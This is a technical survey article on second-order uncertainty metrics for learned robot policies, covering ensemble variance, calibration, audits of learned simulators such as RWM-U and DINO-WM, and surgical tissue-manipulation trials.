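# Second-order uncertainty metrics for learned robot policies

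## How disagreement between models is used to measure a robot's uncertainty

A robot's policy is the learned function that maps what it senses to the action it takes. Engineers can train several versions of one policy, run them all on the same input, and use the spread of the proposed actions to estimate the robot's uncertainty. That spread is the usual measure, and second-order uncertainty metrics measure how it changes, either from one moment to the next or when the robot's input shifts slightly. The best-known second-order metric, agreement volatility, comes from surgical robotics. Thompson, Jordan and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Agreement Volatility* as a signal for when a robot should give control to a human operator and when it should resume work on its own.

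### Policies and unfamiliar situations

The simplest way to obtain a policy is to copy an expert. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) write this as $\hat a = f_\theta(o)$, where a neural network $f$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ takes an observation $o$ and returns an action $\hat a$ close to the one the expert would have chosen. Other policies learn from simulated practice. One example is the soft-tissue system that Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) ran on a surgical robot in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*. It takes two clouds of points, one for the tissue's current shape and one for the desired shape, along with the place where the gripper holds the tissue, and returns a change in the gripper's position and orientation. The largest current policies, called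 vision-language-action (VLA) policies, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

Learned robot policies all encounter situations missing from their training data, because patients, kitchens and cameras vary more than any dataset does. A policy's own errors can also lead to such situations. After a small error takes the robot somewhere the expert never visited, the policy has no relevant data, so its next action is worse and the errors compound. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, and they can cause severe failures. In trials by Thompson, Koe and colleagues, the robot succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts on chicken muscle under familiar conditions, but in 1 of 15 with poor grasp points, unfamiliar tissue shapes or goals that needed several movements in sequence.

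Newer and much larger policies have the same weakness. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven VLA policies in a simulator with 22 kinds of disturbance, among them blurred images, delayed commands and misleading instructions. The policies completed 79–97% of undisturbed tasks and 40–63% of disturbed ones. Different policies were vulnerable to different disturbances. A distracting instruction left one policy with 0.4% of its normal success rate, while several others kept more than 60%. Some policies hold up well against particular changes. The one in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) scored 94.5 under camera changes and 91.7 under language changes on a different benchmark, though the paper limits its claim to changes in how the scene looks.

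The policy gives no warning when its input is poor, because $f_\theta$ returns an action for every input, and the action for a smeared image has the same form as the action for a clear one. Some older VLA policies pick actions from a list and attach a probability to each entry. Many recent ones output continuous movements directly, and Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that these policies provide no explicit probability. Under shifted conditions, they sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat a memorised movement instead.

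### Ensemble variance

The standard approach is to use an ensemble of several models trained for the same task, but with different random starting weights or data order, and run them all on the same input. Training pushes every model to fit the same examples, so the models should agree near those examples. Further away, nothing forces them to agree, and their outputs reflect the differences in how they were trained. Ensembles commonly have five members.

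Ensemble variance puts a number on the disagreement. For $N$ members that propose movements $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_N$ with mean $\bar p$, it is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat p_i - \bar p \rVert^2$$

In this example with invented numbers, five models each propose a movement in millimetres, written as (forward, sideways), first on tissue like the training data and then on tissue unlike it.

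| Model | Familiar tissue | Squared distance from mean | Unfamiliar tissue | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (11, 1) | 2 | (14, 3) | 25 |
| 3 | (9, 0) | 1 | (6, −4) | 32 |
| 4 | (10, −1) | 1 | (9, 5) | 26 |
| 5 | (10, 0) | 0 | (11, −4) | 17 |
| Average | (10, 0) | 0.8 | (10, 0) | 20 |

A robot that executes the mean moves 10 mm straight ahead in both cases. Only the variance differs, at 0.8 mm² in the first case and 20 mm² in the second. Its square root gives the members' spread as a distance, about 0.9 mm in the first case and 4.5 mm in the second. Whether a 4.5 mm spread is a concern depends on what is 4.5 mm away, which the variance doesn't measure.

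Some methods use less compute by training only one model. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off random parts of it each time. Lee and Har make small random changes to the weights of one trained policy and compare the resulting actions. Both methods use much the same formula as an ensemble, but their "members" are not independent attempts at learning the task.

### Ignorance and chance

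A large spread can have two quite different causes. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce; aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not. The words mean "relating to knowledge" and "relating to chance", as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes. The law of total variance separates the two. Lee and Har write it for a robot policy as

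$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x, \mathcal D) = \mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb E(a \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

where $a$ is the action, $x$ the input, and $\theta$ ranges over all the weights that are plausible given the training data $\mathcal D$. For the first term, fix one model, draw many actions from it, measure their spread, and average that spread over the models. This is the aleatoric part. For the second, replace each model by its average action and measure how far those averages lie from each other. This is the epistemic part, and an ensemble approximates it with a handful of values of $\theta$.

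Suppose a post stands between the robot and its goal, and half the demonstrations pass 10 mm to the left and half 10 mm to the right. A policy that has learned this perfectly, and samples its actions from what it has learned, goes left half the time and right half the time, so its sideways movement has a mean of zero and a variance of 100 mm². Every other well-trained member of the ensemble has the same mean and variance, so the law of total variance gives 100 mm² of aleatoric variance and no epistemic variance.

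Yet a robot that computes ensemble variance in the usual quick way, with one action from each of five members, might get three rights and two lefts. The mean is then 2 mm to the right and the variance is 96 mm², nearly five times the figure for the unfamiliar tissue above. There is no ignorance anywhere in it. (The mean action is also a collision. Worse, networks that output a single action and learn by minimising squared error would all converge on the average of the demonstrations, straight at the post, with a variance near zero.)

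*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) simulated this problem with a clockwise and a counter-clockwise path around a circle. The ensemble's actions agreed along each path and scattered in unfamiliar regions, as they should, but they also scattered at the fork, which the training data covered well. Real manipulation involves many such forks, and *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) gives as examples which side the arm reaches in from, when the gripper closes, and which object the robot chooses when several fit the instruction. One partial fix is to start every member from the same random noise, as Lee and Har do with their altered copies, so that only the weights differ. But independently trained networks may still turn the same noise into paths on different sides of the post.

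Suppose finally that each member always takes one side, some left and some right. The law now assigns the entire spread to the epistemic term, although every member has a good plan. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, considers a similar case, in which only two models remain possible and each predicts one outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then extreme if it means disagreement between models, but almost zero if it means the number of models that remain possible.

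The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty has a deeper problem too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification can make "epistemic" always equal both the standard information measure of disagreement between models and the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Its counterexample is an uncertainty that no amount of the usual kind of data reduces, but that one observation of a different kind removes. For instance, if a camera cannot show whether tissue is stiff, more footage will not help, but a single touch would answer the question. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) cite evidence of another problem, which is that adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together breaks down with finite ensembles, the only kind available in practice.

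In practice, ensemble variance can understate or overstate epistemic uncertainty. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which ensemble members converged on similar functions, making the spread too small, and in which the spread followed noise in the data more closely than gaps in it. Ensemble variance therefore measures disagreement, and calling it epistemic uncertainty is an interpretation. That interpretation is reasonable when the task has a single good action but shaky when it has several.

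### Where the practice came from

The method dates from the second half of the 2010s, and its two founding papers now matter mostly for the assumptions later work inherited. In one of these papers, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) showed that a few independently trained networks gave uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those from more elaborate statistical methods. They trained each network on the full dataset and found that random starting weights and random data order were enough to make the networks differ.

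"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" trains each network $m$ to output both a prediction $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. By the law of total variance, the ensemble's total variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$ across networks. The paper also tests using only the variance of the $\mu_m$ and advises against it, but robotics researchers have largely adopted this simpler measure.

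In DAgger, a robot training method, a novice policy and an expert share control while the expert labels the situations that arise, and the novice then trains again on the enlarged dataset. The novice has to act to reach new situations, some of which are dangerous. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) decides who acts by using the variance among the actions predicted by an ensemble of models, which the paper calls doubt. The novice acts only if its action's squared distance from the expert's is below a threshold $\tau$ and the doubt is below a threshold $\chi$; otherwise the expert acts. Their earlier paper, *DropoutDAgger* (2017), used dropout samples for the same purpose.

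The first comparison of the two conditions used ten networks trained to balance a simulated pendulum. Each condition, used alone, let the novice act in the same share of all possible states. Under the doubt condition these states were close to those in the training data, while under the distance condition they were scattered across states where novice and expert happened to agree by chance, many of them dangerous. The doubt condition alone also did better than the distance condition alone in a second simulation, of a running figure with an ensemble of five networks, where the novice learned more for the same loss in the joint performance of novice and expert.

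Menda and colleagues acknowledged two assumptions. The first is that the expert mostly has one way of doing things, which excludes the post example. The second is that familiar states are safe, which fails when a task forces the expert to work close to danger. Later results also count against the second assumption. When Keller and colleagues disturbed a VLA policy's inputs in 2026, some disturbances that their measure of unfamiliarity detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Menda and colleagues also offered no method for choosing $\tau$ and $\chi$.

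Researchers still use the rule as a point of comparison, for example in *CubeDAgger* (2025). Lee, Kang and Kuo replaced the variance with the error a single policy makes when reconstructing its own action from a noisy copy. Across their simulated camera-based tasks, this error predicted failure with an F1 score 42.7% higher than the ensemble's. The F1 score penalises both missed failures and needless requests for help.

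### First-order and second-order measures

Ensemble variance is a first-order measure of how much the models disagree on one input at one moment. A second-order measure is one of how that disagreement changes.

The change can be measured over time. Suppose two attempts at a task both begin with a variance of 20 mm², and one step later the first has a variance of 5 mm² and the second 19 mm². Their variance slopes, the changes between two successive time steps, are −15 mm² and −1 mm². Thompson, Koe and colleagues used this slope, computed separately for position and rotation, instead of the variance itself.

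Agreement volatility measures how sharply the ensemble variance changes with the input, and is defined as the size of the variance's gradient with respect to that input. For example, if one point on the tissue's surface is moved by a millimetre in the data and everything else stays the same, the variance might rise from 20 to 21 or from 20 to 60, and the volatility is higher in the second case. The gradient can be computed from a single moment, whereas a slope over time needs two moments and is also affected by whatever the robot did between them.

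Both are first derivatives in calculus terms, so the name "second-order" can be confusing. The term also has an older meaning in statistics, where a second-order distribution is a probability distribution over predictive distributions. If one model gives a grasp a 70% chance of holding and another gives it 20%, a second-order distribution assigns a weight to each of those forecasts. It describes a single moment and doesn't require any change over time. The two meanings sometimes apply in the same experiment, because an ensemble can serve as a rough second-order distribution and also provide the predictions used to calculate a variance slope. From here on, "second-order" by itself means a change in disagreement, and the statistical object is always called a "second-order distribution". *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) uses the term in a third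 way, measuring how unsteadily a robot's velocity changes by the "second-order difference" of its actions, which involves only one policy and therefore no disagreement.

### Four things called calibration

Calibration means that a stated uncertainty matches the errors or failures that follow. Robotics papers use the word for four separate properties, and a measure can have one without the others.

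Ranking is the weakest form of calibration. It requires that the robot fail more often at tasks with higher uncertainty scores. Keller and colleagues use "calibration" this way, to mean a correlation between score and success, and state that their scores are not failure probabilities.

Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside a predicted interval, so an 80% interval should contain 80% of them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned about the shortcut of building intervals from the plain variance of the networks' predictions. On one standard dataset, the 80% interval built this way from five networks contained only 20% of the outcomes.

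Probability has its everyday meaning here, as in weather forecasts. If 100 movements each have a stated 30% risk of failure, about 30 should fail.

The last is an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate. If 5 in 100 successful runs cross the threshold, the operator can expect a needless request in about 5% of the runs that would have gone well. Thompson, Koe and colleagues set their thresholds this way, using 30 trials that included both successes and failures so they could weigh needless requests against missed failures.

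Multiplying every variance by 100 leaves their ranking unchanged, and an alarm whose threshold is also multiplied by 100 goes off on the same runs as before. But the intervals become ten times wider, which makes them too wide or, if they started too narrow, perhaps about right. Good ranking therefore doesn't support claims about coverage or probability. A correct false-alarm rate is even weaker evidence, because a random number generator with its threshold at the 95th percentile would also interrupt 5% of the good runs, along with 5% of the bad. Lee and Har set their threshold on successful runs alone, 50 for each group of tasks, so nobody has to collect failures. This controls the rate of needless requests, but the share of missed failures still has to be measured on runs that fail.

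## Tests of ensemble disagreement in learned simulators: correct ranking, wrong scale and missed changes

An uncertainty estimate is easiest to check when there is a single right answer to compare it with. Robot policies often lack one, since a robot can be correct to pass a post on either side. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and an action. The actual next state can be recorded, so researchers can compare an ensemble's disagreement with the simulator's error. Three audits from November and December 2026 did this for two published systems.

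Some engineers train a policy in a learned simulator instead of on the robot. Others use the simulator for planning, trying out many action sequences in it and sending the best to the robot. In both cases, each prediction becomes the simulator's next input, so small errors can grow over a rollout. Training also tends to make a policy exploit simulator errors that raise its predicted reward. Ensemble disagreement is the usual protection. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the policy's reward, and MOReL ends a rollout once the models disagree too much. Both use disagreement as a first-order measure.

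### Ranking errors on a walking robot

Li, Krause and Hutter's Robotic World Model simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. It describes the robot with 45 numbers, including body speed, tilt and joint angles, and predicts their values a fiftieth of a second later. Their follow-up, RWM-U, gives the model five output heads and subtracts the standard deviation of the heads' predictions from the reward. Policies train on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

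Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the model, checked that its losses and gradients matched the released code exactly, and measured the released network on ten recorded episodes of simulated walking. The episodes yield 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps. No file records which data the released network was trained on. It may have been trained on these episodes, so the results could be better than they would be on new data.

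Disagreement ranked predictions by error well. Its rank correlation with the error was +0.90 over 100 steps, where +1 would mean that the two put every prediction in the same order. But error grows along a rollout, so anything else that grows will correlate with it, including a count of the steps so far. Disagreement tracked the error better than the step count did at every horizon of 8 steps or more. On 70 shorter stretches of 100 steps, it also did better than the size of the movement the model predicted, which, like the step count, needs no extra computation. The linear correlations with error were +0.68 for disagreement and +0.40 for movement size. Over whole rollouts of 368 steps, the linear correlations were too close to show which of these two signals was better.

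A robot that has to decide when to ask for help must also pick out the bad moments within a rollout, and disagreement was worse at this than at telling a bad rollout from a good one. Across all moments of all 368-step rollouts, Singh found a linear correlation of +0.605 between disagreement and error (a different statistic from the +0.90, and not comparable with it). Much of this correlation came from differences between rollouts, since the averages of the 20 rollouts correlated at +0.878. With both the rollout and the number of steps into it held constant, the correlation was +0.419, and over the first 8 or 32 steps it was indistinguishable from zero.

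A practical test in the companion study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Singh reset the simulator to the robot's true state a limited number of times per rollout, either on a fixed schedule or whenever a warning signal fired. None of the signals, including rescaled ensemble disagreement, beat the fixed schedule. Choosing when to reset is close to the decision a robot faces when it can ask for a limited amount of help.

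### Why the spread is too small

The disagreement was much too small relative to the actual errors. If an estimate is calibrated for coverage and the errors follow a bell curve, 68% of true values fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps, the released network's one-standard-deviation range contained only 4.6% of true values.

Singh separates three causes of the spread understating the error. One is present before errors can build up, since the squared error a single step ahead was already 174 times what the spread implied (interval 82 to 255). The other two are design choices. All five heads sit on one shared trunk, so 89% of each member's parameters are common to all members, and the heads can differ only in how they map the same internal state to a prediction. The released code also averages the five predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all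 members, which removes any differences that had built up.

A small example with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose a robot advances 10 mm per step, and three heads predict 10.9, 11.0 and 11.1 mm. Their spread is about 0.08 mm, but their average is wrong by 1 mm. If the simulator averages the heads at every step, then after 100 steps the simulated robot is 100 mm too far ahead and the spread is still about 0.08 mm. If each head follows its own path instead, the heads reach 1,090, 1,100 and 1,110 mm, and the spread grows to about 8 mm. That spread is a hundred times larger but still far below the 100 mm error, because all three heads share most of the error.

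Letting each head run on its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. In Singh's own rebuilt versions, replacing the shared trunk with five separately trained models but keeping the averaging halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps and raised coverage from 8% to 15%. With both changes, coverage reached 60% for five models on four held-out stretches and 48% for three models on twenty. No version reached 68%. Separate training also changed the number of parameters and the order of the data, so the shared trunk may not explain all of the difference.

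### A predicted variance that shrinks to zero

Each head in RWM-U also outputs $\sigma$, which is meant to express aleatoric uncertainty. Li and colleagues took its tiny values as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness, but Singh traced them to the training loss.

In training, the code draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, forms the sample $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ from the head's prediction $\mu$, and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. The average penalty is

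$$\mathbb E\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+2\sigma(\mu-y)\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon^2]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

since $\mathbb E[\varepsilon]=0$ and $\mathbb E[\varepsilon^2]=1$. Whatever the data look like, the cheapest choice is $\sigma=0$. A head that admits to noise only adds noise to its own samples and pays for it.

The standard alternative, the Gaussian likelihood, has the loss $(\mu-y)^2/2\sigma^2+\log\sigma$. A small $\sigma$ makes the first term very large when the prediction is off, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. The released code includes this option but doesn't use it.

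Singh tested the explanation on artificial data with known noise, which varied 25-fold across the inputs. Training with the released loss gave a predicted $\sigma$ that was 22 times too small and almost the same for every input. Training with the likelihood gave a $\sigma$ that was typically about the right size but followed only a small part of the variation in the noise. On the robot data, the released network's $\sigma$ was 1,827 times smaller than its error at one step.

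RWM-U's penalty uses only the spread between heads, so the collapse doesn't affect it directly. The collapse would be a problem for anyone who followed Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' advice to add the networks' average predicted variance to their spread, because the added term would be close to zero. The fault seems to be rare. Of the ten public code bases Singh found with this kind of variance head, only one could train it this way, as an option.

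### What rescaling repairs

One way to correct a spread that is too small is to multiply it. Singh fitted multipliers on nine of the ten episodes and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each episode had been held out once. The table shows the share of true values within one sigma, for which the target is 68%.

| Steps ahead | As released | One multiplier for all horizons | A separate multiplier per horizon |
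|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% |
| 32 | 7.0% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% |

A single multiplier can't correct the ensemble's spread, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Using a separate multiplier for each horizon corrects one-sigma coverage at every horizon, but two-sigma coverage stays between 83% and 87%, below the 95% target, because large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Anyone concerned about rare, severe failures would be relying on the estimate of these large errors.

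The correction is also less reliable on new data. When rebuilt models were tested on unseen episodes, pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks were calibrated, because overshoots and undershoots averaged out in the pooled figure. Multipliers fitted on one model generally failed on the other, so each new model needs its own multipliers, fitted to recorded outcomes.

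For RWM-U's purpose a constant error in scale would be harmless, since engineers can tune the weight of the penalty. But a weight that suits the first step is nearly five times too lenient by step 100. The scale also differs between simulators. In the companion study, Singh trained new simulators from scratch, and their heads disagreed two to four times as much as the released network's on the same test. With the penalty weight unchanged, a policy trained in one of them learned to end each simulated episode at once. Episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1, because the penalty outweighed anything the policy could earn by walking. (These simulators had other flaws too, including too little training, so the scale of the penalty is only part of the story.)

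### A floor that turns slippery

The ANYmal recordings contain one gait on flat ground, so they can't show how disagreement changes when conditions do. Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with DINO-WM, a simulator that works from camera images. A pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turns each image into numerical features. A smaller network, the predictor, estimates the next features from the last three images and the robot's action, position and velocity. In the task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block around a simulated table.

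Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on different samples of the data and measured disagreement as the spread of their outputs. Since that spread is in feature units, which have no physical meaning, they also trained a small network to estimate the block's position from the features, which let them express the error in pixels of a 512-pixel-wide image. They then ran 200 pairs of rollouts. The two rollouts in each pair had the same starting state and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The predictors forecast one step at a time from real images, so the images they received after the change could show its effects.

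| Change | Physical error, relative to the unchanged rollout | Disagreement, relative to the unchanged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| 80-pixel shove, before the predictors see it | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | about 1 | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding after the pusher let go. Prediction error nearly tripled, but disagreement among the predictors fell. Of all the changes tested, a change in lighting raised disagreement the most, although it did not affect the physics.

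The disagreement of 1.00 for the shove is weak evidence, because the predictors had not yet received an image of it. Two steps later, the displaced block was clearly visible, but disagreement had fallen to 0.74. The alarm threshold was set to produce false alarms in 5% of unchanged rollouts, and it did. It triggered an alarm in only 3% of rollouts with a shove and 2% of those where the floor had become slippery.

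A simpler signal, which Khan and Šiljak call surprise, worked better. It is the difference between the features predicted for the next image and that image's actual features. Surprise doubled on the slippery floor and flagged 85% of the 80-pixel shoves at the same false-alarm rate. But it can only be computed after the next image arrives, so a planner can't use it to assess an action the robot hasn't yet taken.

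The block's movement does not appear to explain the fall in disagreement. Disagreement normally rises with movement, and a sliding block moves more, so movement alone predicts a rise. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps on which the block had moved equally far, the fall became steeper. In a separate series of rollouts, disagreement declined as friction rose, but most of that decline disappeared once they made the same check, because the block had moved less at higher friction.

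### Why the predictors agreed

This could be because DINOv2's features contain no information about the slippery floor, or because the predictors don't use it. A small classifier given only the features could tell slippery rollouts from normal ones moderately well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the features contain at least some of that information.

Khan and Šiljak then replaced the two earlier images in the predictors' input with copies of the current one, which removes every sign of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, where the predictors most need information about motion, the error changed by less than 3% for all three predictors and for the one the original authors released. Substituting images from a different rollout raised the error by 6–65%. The earlier images therefore affect the prediction, but the block's movement between them has little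 effect.

The training data may explain this. The floor was always the same, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Nothing in training rewarded a predictor for estimating the block's speed. When the floor turned slippery, all three predictors made similar errors, predicting that a sliding block would stay roughly where it was.

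This explains why disagreement didn't rise, but it is less clear why it fell. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that a predictor that ignores motion can't distinguish a freely sliding block from one at rest, and a resting block is the easiest case in the training data.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because different starting weights can't supply information that every member ignores. Their experiment supports this for members trained on the same data in the same way, but it doesn't rule out that an ensemble would help if some members had trained on several kinds of floor. They think such training would probably fix this particular case, but argue that something else will always have stayed fixed in training and could be what changes next. They leave a test with different vision networks to future work, so their experiment doesn't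 yet establish the general claim.

The study is also limited to one task, and its three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original. Comparing results within pairs reduces the effect of this shorter training, and the experiments on the input gave the same result with the fully trained predictor. It is still unknown how often an alarm would fire for a better-trained ensemble.

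### Longer rollouts and unfamiliar actions

Under familiar conditions, disagreement in DINO-WM ranked physical errors reasonably well one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Planners need to look further ahead, and when the predictors ran on their own output, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. A simple step count ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did, but in the ANYmal test disagreement beat the step count. The ANYmal model used body measurements and five heads, while DINO-WM used images and three predictors. The systems also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't explain the different results.

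An earlier paper, *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), studied the simulator inside Dreamer, a widely used system that learns from images, on four simulated control tasks. When rollouts began in unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon dropped to normal levels while the error kept growing. Disagreement apparently dropped because the rollouts drifted back towards states that were common in training, whether or not the real system would have gone there. A similar simulator that used body measurements instead of images became unstable, but its disagreement stayed high, which at least gave a warning. Khan and Šiljak looked for the same drift towards familiar states in DINO-WM and didn't find it. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, but it no longer showed which rollouts were going wrong.

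How well disagreement ranks errors also depends on how familiar the actions are. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors near the training data, where the simulator was already most reliable, and got worse further away. Khan and Šiljak quote the paper's figures for five predictors built on DINOv2. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a trained policy chose the actions and 0.027 when the actions were random.

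### Five models are a small sample

An ensemble's variance is also a noisy estimate, regardless of what the models learned, because it is computed from only a handful of predictions.

Suppose each member's output is a single number, and training a new member amounts to drawing from a bell curve with true variance $s^2$. With $M$ members and sample variance $S^2$, the quantity $(M-1)S^2/s^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $M-1$ and whose variance is $2(M-1)$. The standard error of $S^2$, as a share of the true variance, is therefore

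$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S^2)}}{s^2}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

For five members this is 71%. For three it is 100%, for ten 47%, and an error of 10% would take 201 members. (Here $S^2$ divides by $M-1$. Dividing by $M$ changes the estimate by a constant factor and leaves its relative noise as it was.)

If the true variance is 20 mm², then 95% of five-member ensembles will give an estimate between about 2.4 and 56 mm². Running the same ensemble again doesn't help, because the same five models return the same five answers. Outputs with many parts, such as ANYmal's 45 numbers, reduce the noise to the extent that the parts vary independently, but a robot's joints move together, so the reduction is smaller than the number of parts suggests. The formula also assumes that the members' predictions follow a bell curve, which they don't when they split between two sides of a post.

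The noise from having only five heads can't explain the ANYmal result. If the true value behaved like a sixth draw from the same bell curve as the heads, the small sample alone would lower one-sigma coverage from 68% to about 59%, but the measured coverage was 4.6%. The noise doesn't explain the slippery-floor result either, because the drop there is an average over 200 pairs of rollouts. It matters most for a single decision at a single moment, which is what a handoff requires.

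### Three faults with different remedies

These audits found two faults, uncertainty on the wrong scale and changes that all ensemble members miss, and the sampling calculation adds a third problem, estimation noise. The three can look alike because each makes the reported uncertainty differ from the error, but they need different repairs and affect second-order measures differently.

Wrong scale is the easiest of these problems to fix. An engineer with recorded outcomes can rescale the spread for each horizon, or ignore the scale and set an alarm threshold from past runs. A constant scale error doesn't affect comparisons between variance slopes either, because it multiplies every slope by the same factor. A scale error that changes with the horizon does distort the slope. On four of the ANYmal stretches, Singh found that the spread grew 1.6-fold between 1 and 368 steps while the error grew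 13-fold, so the slope of the spread would have shown little of the growth in error.

Adding ensemble members reduces estimation noise but takes more computation. Noise can affect a slope more than a level, because a slope is the difference between two noisy numbers. If two successive five-member estimates of a 20 mm² variance had independent errors, their difference would have a standard error of 20 mm², enough to hide a real change of 15 mm². In practice, the same five models produce both estimates, so some of the error cancels. The amount depends on how similar the two inputs are.

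The hardest failure to fix is when every ensemble member ignores the same information, because no multiplier or threshold can recover it. The remedies are different training data, a model that uses more of its history, or a check against what actually happened, as with surprise. Measuring the change in disagreement over time doesn't obviously help, because disagreement fell on the slippery floor, as if the predictions had become more reliable. Whether a gradient with respect to the input could do better depends on how agreement volatility works.

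All of this evidence comes from simulators, which predict states. None of these studies measured an ensemble of policies, which choose actions. A figure such as 4.6% coverage has no direct counterpart for policies, because there is often more than one right action. The causes of these failures could still apply, since policies can also share a trunk or a pretrained vision network. And if every demonstration took place on the same floor, the policies' training, like that of DINO-WM's predictors, did not teach them to detect a change of floor.

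## Surgical tissue trials in which the change in variance predicted failure better than its level

Researchers can check whether a policy's uncertainty predicts failure even when there is no single right action to compare with. Thompson, Koe and colleagues did this on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for laboratory use, in work they released in January 2025 and revised that August. In their trials, the amount of disagreement between five models predicted the robot's success poorly, but how far that disagreement fell after the robot's first movement predicted it much better.

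### How DeformerNet moves tissue

The robot's policy was the soft-tissue network introduced earlier, which Thach, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe in *DeformerNet*. A depth camera records points on the tissue's visible surface. The network receives 1,024 points for the current shape and 1,024 for the goal shape, with a label on the 50 points nearest where the gripper holds the tissue. It compresses each cloud of points into 256 numbers and turns the combined 512 into a movement and a rotation of the gripper. The robot carries these out, images the tissue again, and repeats until the network outputs almost no movement.

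Training needs no human expert. A simulated robot grasps a soft object and moves its gripper to a random position. The object's final shape becomes the goal, and the movement that produced it becomes the correct answer. This probably makes ensemble variance easier to interpret than for policies that copy people. Once the starting shape, the goal and the grasp are fixed, roughly one movement reaches the goal, so there should be few cases with several correct movements, like the post with a path on either side.

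Thompson, Koe and colleagues trained five copies of DeformerNet from different starting weights on the same 11,566 simulated manipulations of a soft box. They then ran the models on real chicken and bovine tissue with no further training. Every real input differed at least somewhat from the training data, so the models were likely to be uncertain.

### Disagreement in position and rotation

For position, the robot moves by the average of the five proposals, and the uncertainty is the ensemble variance defined earlier.

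Rotation is harder to average because the plain average of the models' rotation matrices, $\hat R_i$, is usually not a rotation. For example, averaging a 10° turn to the left with a 10° turn to the right gives a matrix that shrinks things by 1.5% without turning them. The robot therefore uses the nearest true rotation to the average. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, splits the average into $UDV^\top$, where $D$ holds the stretching and shrinking, and $\hat R = UV^\top$ leaves $D$ out. In the example, $\hat R$ is a rotation of 0°.

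The disagreement in rotation is the average geodesic distance from $\hat R$, meaning the angle of the single turn that would take one orientation to the other:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\arccos\left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\hat R_i^\top \hat R)-1}{2}\right)$$

In the example it is 10°. Thompson, Koe and colleagues call this rotational variance, although it averages angles and not squared distances.

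The printed formula lacks the transpose sign $\top$, which is probably a misprint. If the robot's code has the same omission, the rotational results must be interpreted differently, because the formula would mostly measure how far the robot was about to turn. For example, when five models agree perfectly on a 10° turn, the printed formula gives 20°, while the correct one gives zero.

In symbols, the variance slope for position and rotation is

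$$u(t)=\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_t)-\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{t-1}),\ \ \mathrm{Var}(\hat R_t)-\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{t-1})\big]$$

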